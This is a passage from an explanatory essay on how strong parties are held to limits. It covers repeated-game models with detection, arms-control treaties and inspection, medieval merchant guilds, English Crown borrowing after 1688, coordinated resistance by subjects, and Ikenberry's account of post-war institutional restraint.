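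The formula covers punishment by attack as well as by withdrawal, so a limit that satisfies it may still rest on coercion. This is the case whenever the threatened P is lower than what the strong side would have with no dealings at all. Axelrod's best-known historical example is coercive in this sense. In quiet sectors of the Western Front in the First World War, opposing units avoided killing one another for long periods, and each could answer a breach with shellfire. A party without arms can only raise R, by making dealings with it more valuable to the strong side.

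### Breaches that nobody sees

The analysis so far assumes that every breach is noticed at once, but a party can break many limits in secret. Let q be the chance that the other side notices a breach in any given round. The threshold then becomes (T − R)/[(T − R) + q(R − P)]. Because q multiplies the loss from hostility, R − P, halving the chance of detection raises the threshold as much as halving that loss.

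| Strong side's payoff from hostility (P) | Weight needed if breaches are always seen | Weight needed if the chance is 1 in 10 a round |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.91 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.95 |
| 2.9 | 0.95 | 0.995 |
| 3 or more | no weight suffices | no weight suffices |

Inspection is the natural remedy, and governments have good reason to want it. The world spent $2.7 trillion on its militaries in 2016, or 2.2 per cent of its output, according to Coe and Vaynman's *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2019). Rivals who agreed to limit their arms could settle their disputes on the same terms for less money, and with enough access to each other's territory, neither would have to trust the other. Coe and Vaynman ask why rivals so seldom make such agreements.

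In Coe and Vaynman's model, one state may arm and a second watches it. The second state offers the first better terms on whatever they dispute if the first does not arm, and it can respond to a breach with sanctions, an arms build-up or war. The first state decides whether to allow inspections, which make a breach easier to detect but may also reveal its military weaknesses. Inspection must reveal enough to deter cheating, but not so much that the second state would do better by exploiting what it has learned. If deterring cheating takes more inspection than is safe for the first state, no agreement is possible. Coe and Vaynman show in an appendix that their main results still hold when both states can arm.

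If inspection exposed nothing of military use, the two states could always reach an agreement, however strong the temptation to cheat and however slow the response. Under perfect inspection, the watching state would see a breach at once and respond just as it would have without an agreement, so it would lose nothing by signing. The model assumes that conflict always destroys something of value and that the two states can adjust their terms to share what they save by avoiding it. The result is therefore consistent with the failure of equal restraint at P = 3, where only an unequal bargain was left.

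Some weapons need more inspection than others. Coe and Vaynman expect warships to be easier to limit than cyber weapons because ships are large and look nothing like civilian goods. AI lacks these features, so an agreement on it would be hard to check. States also differ, since one with a free press and privately owned factories has fewer secrets that inspectors might discover by accident than one whose army runs the factories.

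Weak states have particular reason to fear inspection by strong ones, as Iraq did after the 1991 Gulf War. It had suspended its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors. Meanwhile, the United States was helping Saddam Hussein's opponents try to overthrow him, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. Saddam's palaces were large enough to hide weapons work, but he also lived in them, and the office that had concealed the weapons programmes also ran his personal security. Nearly all the visits Iraq obstructed involved sites connected to his residences or security. On captured tapes, he and his officials discuss whether granting the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime. Senior American officials took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003.

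Coe and Vaynman argue that there would have been no war if inspection had not threatened the regime. This goes beyond their evidence, because they assume that Washington wanted above all to end the weapons programmes and would have left a fully inspected Saddam in power. Washington was already trying to overthrow him and might have invaded anyway.

Better surveillance from outside a state can remove the need for inspectors. Coe and Vaynman credit spy satellites with the success of the first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks, after similar American and Soviet talks had failed in 1964. A neutral inspector could also report whether a state was complying and reveal nothing else, but the state may doubt that the inspector is neutral or able to keep spies out. *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* (Weisiger 2024) still lists proving compliance without exposure to espionage among the main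 technical challenges.

The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran was a compromise of this kind. Inspectors had wide access to reactors and centrifuge plants but not to military bases, where they might have gathered information for an air strike. Critics thought the access was too limited, but Coe and Vaynman reply that an agreement with perfect inspection might have been too dangerous for Iran to accept. In 2018 the United States left the agreement, although international inspectors had reported that Iran was complying. The inspections had given the United States grounds for confidence in Iran, but they did not add any penalty for an American withdrawal.

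### The Washington Naval Treaty, 1922

Arms treaties are a good test of whether limits depend on how harmful hostility would be and how easily breaches can be detected. They are weaker evidence that restraint is possible without coercion, because a rival's weapons leave a state worse off than if it had no dealings with that rival. A threat to resume building them is therefore coercive in the narrow sense.

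Five powers signed the naval treaty in February 1922. It capped the total tonnage of their capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers) at 525,000 tons each for the United States and Britain, 315,000 for Japan, and 175,000 each for France and Italy, a ratio of roughly 5:5:3:1.67:1.67. The signatories agreed to build almost no new capital ships for ten years, and no new one could exceed 35,000 tons or carry guns larger than 16 inches.

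The cost of a naval arms race mattered to the strongest party as well as the weaker one. The United States had the industry to outbuild everyone else and would probably have won a race, but Congress did not want to pay for one. Largely for that reason, the country accepted equality with Britain and gave up much of a building programme already under way. Japan accepted a smaller fleet because it would have fallen further behind in an unlimited race, and because the Americans and British agreed not to add fortifications at most of their bases in the western Pacific.

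The treaty did not provide for inspectors. Capital ships took years to build, usually in the open, and the British Admiralty expected that it would soon hear of a new battleship "from one source or another" (quoted in Coe and Vaynman). Spies might have missed a small excess in tonnage, but the Admiralty thought a large one would be obvious.

The same governments failed to limit armies and air forces. Conscripts could swell an army quickly, and factories that made civilian aircraft could switch to bombers, so limits on either would have needed inspection. Allied inspectors had shown in Germany after 1919 that inspection could work. But Britain resisted being inspected because its stocks of war material had run dangerously low. The First Lord of the Admiralty spoke of the "bareness of the cupboard", and ministers worried that France would stop relying on Britain's guarantee against Germany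 if it discovered the shortage.

Spending on large warships stayed down for more than a decade, while other kinds of arming continued. Japan gave notice in December 1934 that it would leave, and the treaty lapsed at the end of 1936. Although everyone could see what Japan was doing, the treaty ended because the Japanese navy resented the ratio and leaders who meant to expand in Asia had come to prefer an arms race to limits on warships. Some Japanese cruisers had exceeded the limit of 10,000 tons a ship, but this cheating did not end the treaty.

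### The Biological Weapons Convention, 1972

The Biological Weapons Convention bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons. It opened for signature in April 1972 and took effect in 1975. It does not provide for routine inspections. A state that suspects another of cheating can complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

The Soviet Union signed at once and then enlarged its programme. From about 1973 it hid much of the work inside Biopreparat, an organisation that officially made vaccines and other medical products, and tens of thousands of people eventually took part. In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. American officials suspected a leak but could not prove it. Only in 1992, under Boris Yeltsin, did Russia admit that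 the programme had existed.

Germ weapons have every feature that Coe and Vaynman say makes a limit hard to monitor. Laboratories can make them quickly, in small buildings, with equipment that also makes vaccines. The treaty banning them is still consistent with the theory, because Coe and Vaynman count something as a deal only if neither side actually arms. Washington and Moscow signed the treaty but did not meet that standard.

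The United States appears to have complied with the ban, but this is weak evidence for reciprocity because President Nixon had already renounced biological weapons in 1969, before the treaty existed. He did so partly because officials thought the weapons added little to a nuclear arsenal. Scholars of treaty compliance often face this problem, since governments tend to sign treaties that require what they already intend to do. American compliance also did not reassure Moscow. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat, wrote after moving to the United States that he had long believed the Americans were running a secret programme too.

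### The INF Treaty, 1987

In the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of December 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to give up all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. By June 1991 they had destroyed 2,692 of these missiles, 1,846 Soviet and 846 American.

Earlier treaties had covered missiles in fixed silos, which satellites could count. These missiles were smaller, and their launchers could move at night. In the first round of talks, from 1980 to 1983, the United States proposed inspections of any missile site at any time. The Soviet Union refused because it expected the inspectors to study its other weapons. American officials eventually decided they could not accept their own proposal either, because it would have let Soviet inspectors into factories that held stealth and radar secrets. The CIA recommended doing without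 inspections.

When talks resumed in 1985, the negotiators looked for a form of inspection that would reveal less. The United States proposed intrusive checks at a single production plant, with a sensor that could detect whether a missile leaving the plant was the banned type without showing how the permitted ones worked. Soviet leaders had meanwhile concluded that their generals opposed inspection mainly to hide waste and incompetence. Inspectors might embarrass the army but would hardly change the balance of power. American officials knew that the Soviet Union could still hide some violations, but judged that the checks would deter cheating well enough.

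Wolfsthal (2020), in *Why Arms Control?*, writes that verified agreements between the superpowers arguably kept the nuclear arms race from getting worse, though he also gives luck a good deal of credit for America's survival. The effect of the agreements is hard to confirm because nobody can observe how the Cold War would have gone without them. The INF Treaty is easier to judge than most, because inspectors could count the missiles as the two sides destroyed them.

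The right to inspect under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty expired in 2001, thirteen years after the treaty took effect. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of having tested a banned cruise missile, which Russia denied, and in August 2019 the United States withdrew. American officials also objected that China, which had never been a party, was free to build such missiles. China's freedom to build them made the limit less valuable to the United States, whether or not Russia complied.

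Five years passed between the public accusation and the withdrawal. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), a think tank sceptical of arms control, argues that Washington is usually reluctant to act on violations because it wants to protect the negotiating process. It says Washington keeps observing agreements long after its opponents have stopped. If so, q in the formula should be the chance that the other side both sees a breach and responds to it. That chance will often be even lower when the injured party is weak, because a weak party may depend on the dealings it would have to end in response.

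## Rulers bound by merchants, lenders and subjects

A king who can seize anything in his realm will have trouble borrowing. Suppose a merchant has 100 to lend and the king could turn it into 130. If the king repaid 110, the merchant would gain 10 and the king 20. But once the king has the money, he does better to keep it all. If nobody can make him pay, the merchant will expect this and refuse to lend, so the king's freedom to default costs him 20.

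Economists call this a commitment problem. A bargain that would benefit both sides fails because one of them will later be able to break it and will want to. Thomas Schelling, an economist who studied bargaining and threats, argued in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that the power to bind oneself can therefore be an advantage. Legal textbooks list the right to be sued among a company's privileges. A company that nobody could sue would struggle to borrow or to sign a contract. No higher court could order kings to pay, so only the people they dealt with could hold them to a promise.

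### Merchants who stay away

Around 1241 a Flemish merchant in the English town of Boston accused a local trader of not repaying a loan. English merchants broke into the Flemings' lodgings, beat them, put several in the stocks and stole their silver cups. Edward I complained in 1283 that many merchants were staying away from England because their property was not safe there. He stood to lose revenue, but a ruler could also gain by robbing foreign merchants or by not paying to protect them. The merchants could seldom retaliate by force, because until the fifteenth century walls and castles gave defenders the advantage.

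Greif, Milgrom and Weingast (1994), in *Coordination, Commitment, and Enforcement*, argue that merchant guilds solved this problem. They use a model to explain why a merchant's refusal to come back after a ruler robs him is usually not enough to deter the ruler, although the theory of repeated games suggests that it might be. Greif sets out the model again in a later chapter, *Securing Property Rights from the Grabbing Hand of the State*.

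To illustrate the model with invented figures, suppose that n merchants bring a city trade worth 200n − n² a year. Trade is greatest with 100 merchants, at 10,000, or 100 each. The city taxes it at 10 per cent and spends half the tax on protecting the merchants, which leaves 500. If the city leaves one merchant unprotected, it saves 5, and he never returns. But the market is so crowded that the others make nearly all the sales he would have made, so total trade falls by only 1 a year and the city's net income by 0.05.

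If the city values each year three-quarters as much as the year before, a yearly loss that begins next year counts as three times its yearly amount. The city therefore loses 0.15 when the one merchant leaves, far less than the 5 it saved. If two of his friends leave with him, it loses only 1.35. In Greif's version, each merchant is a vanishingly small part of the trade, so at the most profitable volume the city loses nothing when one leaves and is not deterred, however patient it is.

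An embargo by all the merchants would cost the city its whole income of 500 a year. Even if the guild has only a 1 in 100 chance of discovering that the city has cheated one member, the expected loss is 15, and cheating no longer pays. In general, the threat of an embargo deters cheating only if the city gives the next year a weight of at least c/τ, where c is the cost of protection per unit of trade and τ is the tax rate. Here that minimum is 0.5. A higher tax makes the merchants safer because the city has more to lose.

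| What follows when the city cheats one merchant | Gain to the city | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| He leaves | 5 | 0.15 |
| He and two friends leave | 5 | 1.35 |
| 1 in 100 chance of an embargo that 80 merchants break | 5 | 0.60 |
| 1 in 100 chance of an embargo that all observe | 5 | 15 |

Eighty merchants might well break an embargo. When most merchants stay away, the few who still come are valuable to the city, so it has good reason to treat them well. With these figures, up to eighty could trade safely, protected only by each one's own threat to leave, and the city would lose only 4 per cent of its trade. Greif and his co-authors conclude that a guild had to be able to punish its own members. Many guilds controlled trade in their home towns, so a merchant who broke an embargo abroad could lose his living at home.

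Harbord and von der Fehr (2011) dispute this last step in *Coordination, Compensation and the Expansion of Trade*. In their version of the model, a guild must be able to restrict its membership but does not need to punish anyone. Both versions imply that unorganised merchants have little leverage, however much their trade is worth in total.

### The Germans in Bruges

German merchants obtained trading privileges in Bruges in 1252, but the city repeatedly violated them. In 1280 the Germans and most of the other foreign merchants moved their business to nearby Aardenburg, and after two years of negotiation Bruges signed a new agreement. It then kept its word to the Italians and Spaniards but went on mistreating the Germans. The Germans' local organisation, the Kontor, included only merchants who happened to be in Bruges, so it could not stop other Germans from coming to trade during an embargo.

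The German towns gained that hold by punishing towns that did not join their embargoes. In 1284, after Norwegians had plundered a German ship, the towns stopped exporting grain, flour, vegetables and beer to Norway and posted ships in the Danish straits to catch German smugglers. Bremen refused to take part, so the others expelled its merchants from every Kontor abroad. According to a chronicler, famine forced the Norwegians to make amends. The Germans left Bruges again in 1307, without the other foreigners, and this time the city kept the agreement that followed. By 1358 the towns had formed the Hansa, a league that threatened to permanently exclude any member that broke a new embargo. Cologne refused the special privileges that Bruges offered it, and Bruges came to terms in 1360.

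The best evidence for the theory is the contrast after 1282, when the same city, following the same boycott, respected well-organised merchants but cheated badly organised ones. But Greif chose cases that illustrate his model, and the Germans may have gained leverage after 1284 simply because their trade was growing.

Other historians regard the guilds mainly as cartels that extracted privileges and kept out competitors. Greif replies that a cartel theory cannot easily explain why powerful rulers helped foreign merchants to organise, or why trade grew when they did. The first point is weaker than the second, because a ruler might also have liked a cartel that shared its profits with him. The merchants themselves were under no similar restraint, and Greif accepts that the Hansa, once secure, used its power to crush rival traders.

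A boycott is a withdrawal of cooperation. The Hansa coerced its own members with fines and expulsion, but it did nothing to Bruges beyond withdrawing German trade. The same is true of Norway if the patrols stopped only German ships, though the famine there shows that withdrawing trade can do as much harm as an attack. The boycott worked on Norway because the Norwegians had no other supplier nearby.

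Genoese merchants withdrew from Persia for longer after a promise of good treatment failed. The ruler of Tabriz confiscated Genoese merchants' goods in 1340, and Genoa forbade its citizens to trade there. A merchant named Tommaso Gentile fell ill on the road to China and came home through Tabriz, and his father had to justify the journey to Genoa's board of overseas trade. The board acquitted him because he had carried no merchandise. In 1344 Tabriz promised compensation and good treatment. The Genoese returned, and robbers killed many of them and took goods worth 200,000 lire. A later ruler invited the Italians back but could not give the guarantees they wanted, so they stayed away and both sides lost the trade. The embargo had brought the first ruler to negotiate, but it did not make the promise that followed any more reliable.

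### Lenders and the English Crown

A ruler has less to fear from a boycott if others can replace the people he has robbed. Edward I confiscated the wealth of England's Jews in the late thirteenth century, once Italian merchants had expanded their operations and could lend to him instead. Philip IV of France did the same to the Templars in similar circumstances.

In *Constitutions and Commitment*, North and Weingast (1989) cite both cases to explain why a king's wish to borrow again often failed to make him repay. They put even more emphasis on war, because it lowers the weight a king gives to the future in the repeated game. A king who may lose his throne this year cares little about the terms of next year's loan, so he is most likely to default in wartime, when he has borrowed most.

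The Stuart kings, who ruled England for most of the seventeenth century, were notoriously bad debtors. In 1617 James I borrowed almost £100,000 in London for one year at 10 per cent. He paid the interest but refused to return the principal and made the lenders renew the loan. In 1624 the Crown cut the rate to 8 per cent but did not pay it, and the lenders waited until 1628 for their money. In 1640 the government seized £130,000 of bullion that merchants had left in the Tower of London for safety. In 1672 it stopped payment on debts of more than a million pounds. The early Stuarts got many of their loans by threats, so lenders could not simply stop lending.

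In the Glorious Revolution of 1688, a coalition of James II's opponents and former supporters drove him out and offered the throne to William and Mary. From then on the Crown needed Parliament's consent to raise taxes or change the terms of a loan, and it could no longer dismiss judges who ruled against it. Parliament assigned particular taxes to pay the interest on each new long-term loan. The Bank of England, founded by the government's creditors in 1694, could not lend to the Crown without Parliament's consent, and a government that stopped paying the Bank would have had trouble borrowing through it again.

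North and Weingast argue that these changes made the government's promises credible, and they use public borrowing as their main evidence.

| Year | Government debt (£ million) | Interest on loans to the government |
|---|---|---|
| 1688 | 1.0 | 6–30% (small short-term loans only) |
| 1695 | 8.4 | 8–14% (long-term loans of 1693–94) |
| 1697 | 16.7 | 6.3% |
| 1720 | 54.0 | 5% (1721) |
| 1730 | 51.4 | 3% (1731) |

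The English government's debt rose from 2 or 3 per cent of national output to about 40 per cent in nine years. A borrower who wants much more money normally has to pay a higher interest rate, but the government came to pay a lower one, so North and Weingast infer that lenders had begun to consider the government a safer debtor.

### Did lenders notice 1688?

If property had been insecure before 1688, investors would have demanded a higher return for the risk, and that return should have fallen once the danger passed. In 1996, Gregory Clark looked for such a fall in figures on the land, houses, tithes, rent charges and private bonds that English charities held between 1540 and 1837. He found no response to any political event of the seventeenth century and concluded that private property had been secure since at least 1600. Hodgson, in *1688 and All That*, dates relatively secure property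 rights to the thirteenth century.

These findings weaken the broader claim that the revolution made property safe and so set off economic growth. They do less to weaken the claim about the Crown's own debts, because a king can default on his bankers while the courts protect everyone's farms, roughly as the Stuarts did.

*Institutional reforms, financial development and sovereign debt Britain 1690-1790* (Sussman and Yafeh, 2006) finds that British interest rates stayed high and volatile for four decades after the revolution, partly because of war, and moved together with rates in Holland. Britain did not borrow more cheaply than European states that protected property less. In an earlier paper, Sussman and Yafeh found that the extra interest lenders charged Britain for risk rose in the decades after 1688. Rates did fall from 14 to 3 per cent, as North and Weingast reported, but the 14 per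 cent was an emergency wartime rate, and much of the fall came after peace returned in 1713.

David Stasavage raised a different problem, which Woodruff (2010) recounts. Parliament's veto could stop the king from repudiating a debt, but it could not make anyone raise the taxes to pay it. Lenders therefore also needed a majority in Parliament that wanted to pay them. In later work, Stasavage linked cheaper borrowing to periods when the Whigs, the party closest to the government's creditors, were in control. If he is right, lenders cared at least as much about who held power as about the rules.

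The growth of the debt is harder to explain away than the fall in interest, but taxes may account for much of it. In his later chapter *Institutions*, Clark puts government spending at 2.2 per cent of national income between 1600 and 1688. It soon passed 10 per cent, almost all of it for war. A government with that much more revenue can carry more debt even if its character has not changed. Parliament granted the revenue because it now had a say in how the king spent it, so higher taxes and tighter limits on the king were parts of one bargain. That bargain protected the owners of wealth, whom Parliament represented, while many of the new taxes were excises and customs duties that fell on everyone who bought the goods.

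The king's creditors withdrew cooperation by refusing to lend, and Parliament did so by refusing to vote taxes. But North and Weingast argue that the settlement was also self-enforcing because Parliament could threaten to depose a king who broke it, which is coercion. The threat was credible because Englishmen had removed Charles I and James II within forty years. North and Weingast also think the opposition would probably have lost if the Crown had possessed a standing army like those of France and Spain. England after 1688 is therefore a poor example of creditors restraining a ruler by themselves. William also had an incentive that did not involve force, since the settlement paid for his war against France. This probably helps explain why he kept to terms that the Stuarts had resisted.

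### Subjects who resist together

Historians still disagree about what the revolution achieved. Koyama's *Political and Institutional Development in England* (2026) studies 750 members of the Restoration Parliament and concludes that the revolution's main result was a stable coalition among the elite, rather than security of property. Cox's *Was the Glorious Revolution a Constitutional Watershed?* asks whether the settlement changed the course of politics or only summarised changes that had already happened. Even if it only summarised them, the settlement may still have mattered, for a reason that Weingast worked out a few years after his article with North.

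*The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law* (Weingast 1997) treats the defence of rights as a coordination problem among citizens. Suppose a king can take 3 from either the townspeople or the landowners, and this year he chooses the townspeople. Resisting costs each group 1 and succeeds only if both groups resist.

| Who resists | Result for the townspeople | Result for the landowners |
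|---|---|---|
| Nobody | −3 | 0 |
| Only the townspeople | −4 | 0 |
| Only the landowners | −3 | −1 |
| Both | −1 | −1 |

The townspeople would resist if the landowners helped, because they would lose 1 instead of 3. But the landowners lose nothing by not resisting, whatever the townspeople do. The townspeople can foresee this, so they don't resist either. The king gets his 3, though the two groups could have stopped him at a combined loss of 2.

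The landowners' calculation changes if they may be next. Let p be the chance that a king who gets away with it will take 3 from them next year, and let s be their confidence that the townspeople will resist this year. Suppose that successful resistance ends the danger for good, and that the landowners care as much about next year as about this one. Joining costs them 1 and saves them 3 × p × s on average, so they join if p × s is at least one third. If they are certain to be next, they need to be only one-third confident that the townspeople will resist. If their chance of being next is one half, they need to be two-thirds confident. If that chance is below one third, they don't join even if they are certain that the townspeople will resist.

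Once the landowners are afraid enough, the two groups are in an assurance game, where each wants to resist if the other will. They may still fail to resist if either doubts the other, and a king can exploit that doubt. He might offer the landowners 1 of the 3 he takes if they stay quiet. They would then lose 2 in total by joining, so p × s must be at least two thirds for them to join.

James II came close to succeeding in this way. In the 1680s the Crown rewrote the charters of many English boroughs to shut the Whigs out of Parliament. The rechartered boroughs returned 104 members, only one of them a Whig. The king's Tory supporters went along with this because they gained from it. Between 1686 and 1688 James began to treat the Tories the same way, and they joined the Whigs in removing him. In the model's terms, he raised p for the group whose inaction he depended on.

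A clear written limit mainly affects s. People disagree about which taxes and arrests are unjust, so a wronged group can't be sure that others will agree it was wronged. If a well-known document forbids the king to raise money without Parliament, townspeople and landowners can both recognise a breach, and each group knows that the other recognises it too. A breach may also raise p, because a king who ignores the rule when it protects the townspeople could ignore it when it protects the landowners. The Declaration of Rights of 1689 listed acts of this kind, and North and Weingast describe the list as the trigger for removing a future king. The list could have worked this way even if it contained no new rights.

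Officials who carry out a ruler's orders face a similar problem. One who alone refuses to make an unlawful arrest will probably lose his post, but a ruler can hardly dismiss everyone at once. Dragu and Polborn argue that well-publicised human rights laws can help officials predict one another's behaviour, and so make governments more likely to obey legal limits. On this view, publicity matters as well as wording, because officials cannot coordinate around a law they have not heard of.

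A written limit will not protect a group that others regard as a special case. When Edward I robbed the Jews, his Christian subjects had little reason to think they would be next, so p was close to zero and no document could have protected the Jews. A document can even single out such a group. The Declaration of Rights allowed Protestants, but not Catholics, to keep arms for their defence.

A ruler who stays within limits for fear of revolt is being coerced by subjects, as a realist would expect. But Weingast's reasoning does not depend on violence, because subjects who withheld only their taxes or labour would still need to act together, like the merchants in Bruges. The Hansa got its members to do so by punishing those who traded during an embargo. A written limit is a weaker remedy, since it only gives each group more reason to expect the other to act, and it fails if one group is content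 to let the other suffer.

### A court that can depose its leader

Every ruler depends on some people to fight and govern for him. Myerson (2008), in *The Autocrat's Credibility Problem and Foundations of the Constitutional State*, considers a leader who needs supporters to win power and can pay them only after he has won. By then he needs them less and is tempted not to pay. Potential supporters expect this, so a leader who answers to nobody can recruit only a limited number.

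Myerson's remedy is for the leader to bring his supporters together in a court that could cause his downfall. If the leader cheats a captain of a promised estate and the captain can only complain in private, the leader loses one captain and keeps the estate. But if the captain can complain to all the other supporters, they will doubt that the leader will reward them, and may desert him together. This gives the leader good reason to keep his promises, and because everyone can see that, he can recruit more supporters. He gains by giving them the power to ruin him, much as a medieval city gained by letting foreign merchants organise.

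Supporters who desert the leader only withdraw their cooperation, while those who arrest him or replace him with a rival coerce him. In practice, desertion often leads to overthrow, so the distinction may not matter to him. Either way, the court protects its own members, and it has no reason to object when the leader robs peasants unless it shares in what they produce.

Not every council or party congress amounts to such a court. Meng argues in *Accessing the State* that institutions constrain dictators only if they give other elites real access to the state, which empowers potential challengers and reduces the leader's discretion over power and resources. By this test, a constitution or ruling party that leaves the leader in control of all offices and money is a voluntary limit, regardless of its written rules.

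The need for challengers also helps to explain why many rulers refuse to bind themselves even when doing so would raise their revenue. *Capitalist Investment and Political Liberalization* (Myerson 2008) presents a second model, in which a ruler's power to expropriate keeps investors away. Liberalising would attract investment and raise his revenue, but also increase his risk of losing office. Suppose he collects 100 a year and has a 5 per cent chance of being overthrown each year. He can expect about twenty years in power and 2,000 in revenue. If liberalising raised his revenue to 150 a year but doubled the risk, he could expect about ten years and 1,500. A ruler who thought only of his own income would therefore refuse, even though liberalising would make his country better off.

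## Dominant states that bind themselves through institutions

Some states that won great wars have built institutions that limited how they could use their power, even though their rivals were exhausted and they could often dictate terms. Ikenberry (2000), in *After Victory*, calls this strategic restraint and explains it by the victor's interests rather than kindness.

### A bargain after victory

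In Ikenberry's account, victory brings a windfall of power that a leading state can use in different ways. It can dominate, using its strength to win each dispute as it arises. It can go home and abandon the others to their quarrels. Or it can try to turn its lead into lasting rules that the others will accept. He argues that leading states have had good reasons to prefer rules:

1. The victor's lead is greatest just after the war and will shrink as other states recover.
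2. It therefore wants rules that will still favour it when it can no longer impose them.
3. Weaker states fear that it will dominate or abandon them, and they will not commit themselves to its rules while they expect either.
4. The victor gives up some of its freedom to use its power now, and in return the weaker states accept an order that suits it in the long run.
5. They will believe the offer only if the victor would find it hard to go back on. Interlocking institutions raise the cost of doing so, and an open democracy lets foreign governments watch its policy take shape and argue against it.

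An example with invented figures shows when this bargain benefits a dominant state. Suppose a victor could take 10 a year by dominating while its lead lasts, and 2 a year afterwards, when nobody owes it any favours. Under institutions that outlast its lead, it would get 7 a year throughout. Domination would therefore bring it 3 a year more during its lead and 5 a year less afterwards. If the lead will last twenty years, institutions are the better choice at interest rates up to about 5 per cent a year. If it will last forty years, the limit is about 2.5 per cent. These limits assume that the victor expects the others to keep to the rules once it is weaker. If it sees only an even chance of that, the limit for a twenty-year lead falls to about 3 per cent. On these figures, a victor that expected to stay ahead for ever would have no reason to bind itself.

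Weaker states also have a reason to hesitate, since they might get better terms by waiting if the victor is going to decline. Ikenberry replies that a wide gap in power makes them keener to settle, because it increases the danger that they will be dominated or abandoned in the meantime and gives the victor more to offer. He therefore expects the most ambitious institutions where the gap is widest and the states are democracies.

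The strong side in the repeated games described earlier wanted only what it could take or trade for in each round, and a wider power gap made it harder to restrain. Ikenberry's victor also wants other states to commit themselves for decades, which they can refuse to do. This gives them leverage even when the gap is wide, but only if the victor cares about a future in which it is weaker.

Ikenberry compares the resulting order to a constitution. A party that loses an election under a working constitution can accept defeat because the constitution limits what the winner can do. Similarly, institutions among states can reduce what a state gains from being the strongest, so that other states do not have to fight it or unite against it.

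### Three settlements

The great powers that made peace in 1648 and 1713 relied mainly on dividing and balancing power. Ikenberry dates the first serious attempt to use binding institutions to 1815, when Britain was the leading power after Napoleon's defeat. He argues that a proposed general security guarantee failed because undemocratic states could not make binding commitments, and because the foreign policy of Tsar Alexander I of Russia was especially personal and erratic.

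In 1919 the leading Western powers were democracies, and President Woodrow Wilson wanted a League of Nations to keep the peace. European leaders feared both American domination and abandonment, and tried to draw the United States into a commitment to their security. Ikenberry thinks a bargain was achievable. He attributes its failure to Wilson's stubborn convictions, poor use of American power and missed opportunities. The US Senate never approved the peace treaty, and the country stayed out of the League. The Senate's role complicates the theory, because a legislature that makes a democracy's promises hard to revoke can also prevent the democracy from making them.

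The main case is the United States at the end of the Second World War. Its lead over other states was much larger than in 1919, or than Britain's had been in 1815, and the ruined countries of Europe were eager for commitments. Between 1944 and 1951 it led the creation of the International Monetary Fund (IMF) and the World Bank, the United Nations, NATO and a security treaty with Japan. NATO's members promised to treat an armed attack on one as an attack on all. The alliance eased European fears of abandonment by committing the United States to Europe's defence, and fears of domination by giving smaller members a place in its councils. The economic institutions gave them a similar place in decisions about money and trade.

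The Soviet Union won the same war and chose to dominate its neighbours in eastern Europe. Roland (2003) observes in a review that Ikenberry concentrates on modern states that are not predators. Ikenberry can attribute the contrast to the Soviet Union not being a democracy, but a weak state cannot choose which kind of victor it faces.

### The Soviet threat and the ways out

Realists such as Randall Schweller and Mearsheimer reply that the Soviet threat explains the same facts. With a hostile army in the middle of Europe, the United States and its allies needed each other, so the United States had good reason to treat them well whatever the treaties required. On this view, American restraint towards western Europe rested partly on coercion by a third party. Ikenberry concedes that the Cold War reinforced cooperation among the democracies and makes the effect of institutions hard to judge.

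Ikenberry therefore looks at what happened after the Soviet threat ended. Mearsheimer had warned in 1990 that Europe would become less stable after the Cold War, and balance-of-power theory implied that NATO would weaken and its members would drift back into rivalry. Yet the United States, western Europe and Japan stayed close through the 1990s, and there was little sign of an alliance forming against the United States. Ikenberry also thinks Soviet leaders accepted a united Germany inside NATO partly because Western institutions made the West less likely to exploit Soviet weakness.

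Realists have other explanations for the calm. William Wohlforth argued that the American lead was too large for anyone to challenge, and Michael Mastanduno argued that Washington used its resources to reassure and win over its allies. Either could explain why the allies did not turn against the United States. To show that institutions restrained the United States, Ikenberry would need evidence of American leaders giving up something valuable because of them. Roberts (2001), in *Pushing Restraint*, complained that Ikenberry's book contained too little history.

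The United States also kept several ways to limit its commitments. It can veto any substantive decision of the UN Security Council. The NATO treaty lets each member decide what help to send an ally under attack, and lets any member leave on a year's notice. Ikenberry himself writes that Washington tried to bind other states while leaving itself as free as possible.

A treaty can bind a government that has the right to leave it. The government cannot make its former partners keep trusting it, and if they would respond by closing its military bases or buying their weapons elsewhere, leaving would do it harm that it could not prevent. But if they depend on it so heavily that they would stay whatever it did, the treaty's limits are voluntary in practice. The allies that most need American protection are therefore the least able to hold the United States to its promises.

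In 2003 the United States sought the Security Council's backing to invade Iraq, failed to get it and invaded anyway. France and Germany opposed the war, and Turkey's parliament refused to let American troops attack from Turkish territory. The allies could speak freely and withhold their help, as Ikenberry's theory predicts, but this did not stop the invasion. The war does not refute his theory, which mainly concerns how the democracies treat one another, but it does suggest that institutions of this kind offer little protection to states outside them.

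In *Reflections on After Victory* (2019), Ikenberry reassesses his arguments in light of the Iraq War, the rise of China, the debate over whether America is an empire, and what he calls the Trump administration's "radical assault" on the post-1945 order. He concedes that he initially overstated continuity after 1989.

### Do treaties change behaviour?

Three settlements are too few to separate the effect of institutions from other causes. Studies of treaties can compare many countries over many years, and several had found that governments usually keep the treaties they sign, with little enforcement. In *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) largely accepted this finding but argued that compliance is often high because governments write treaties that require little more than they would have done anyway.

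A shallow treaty requires little change in a government's conduct, while a deep one requires substantial change and so usually gives the government more to gain by cheating. Deterring that cheating takes a heavier penalty. States' compliance with shallow treaties is therefore poor evidence that they would keep a deep one without enforcement. This matters for limits on dominant states because the limits they are easiest to persuade to sign are those that require them to give up nothing.

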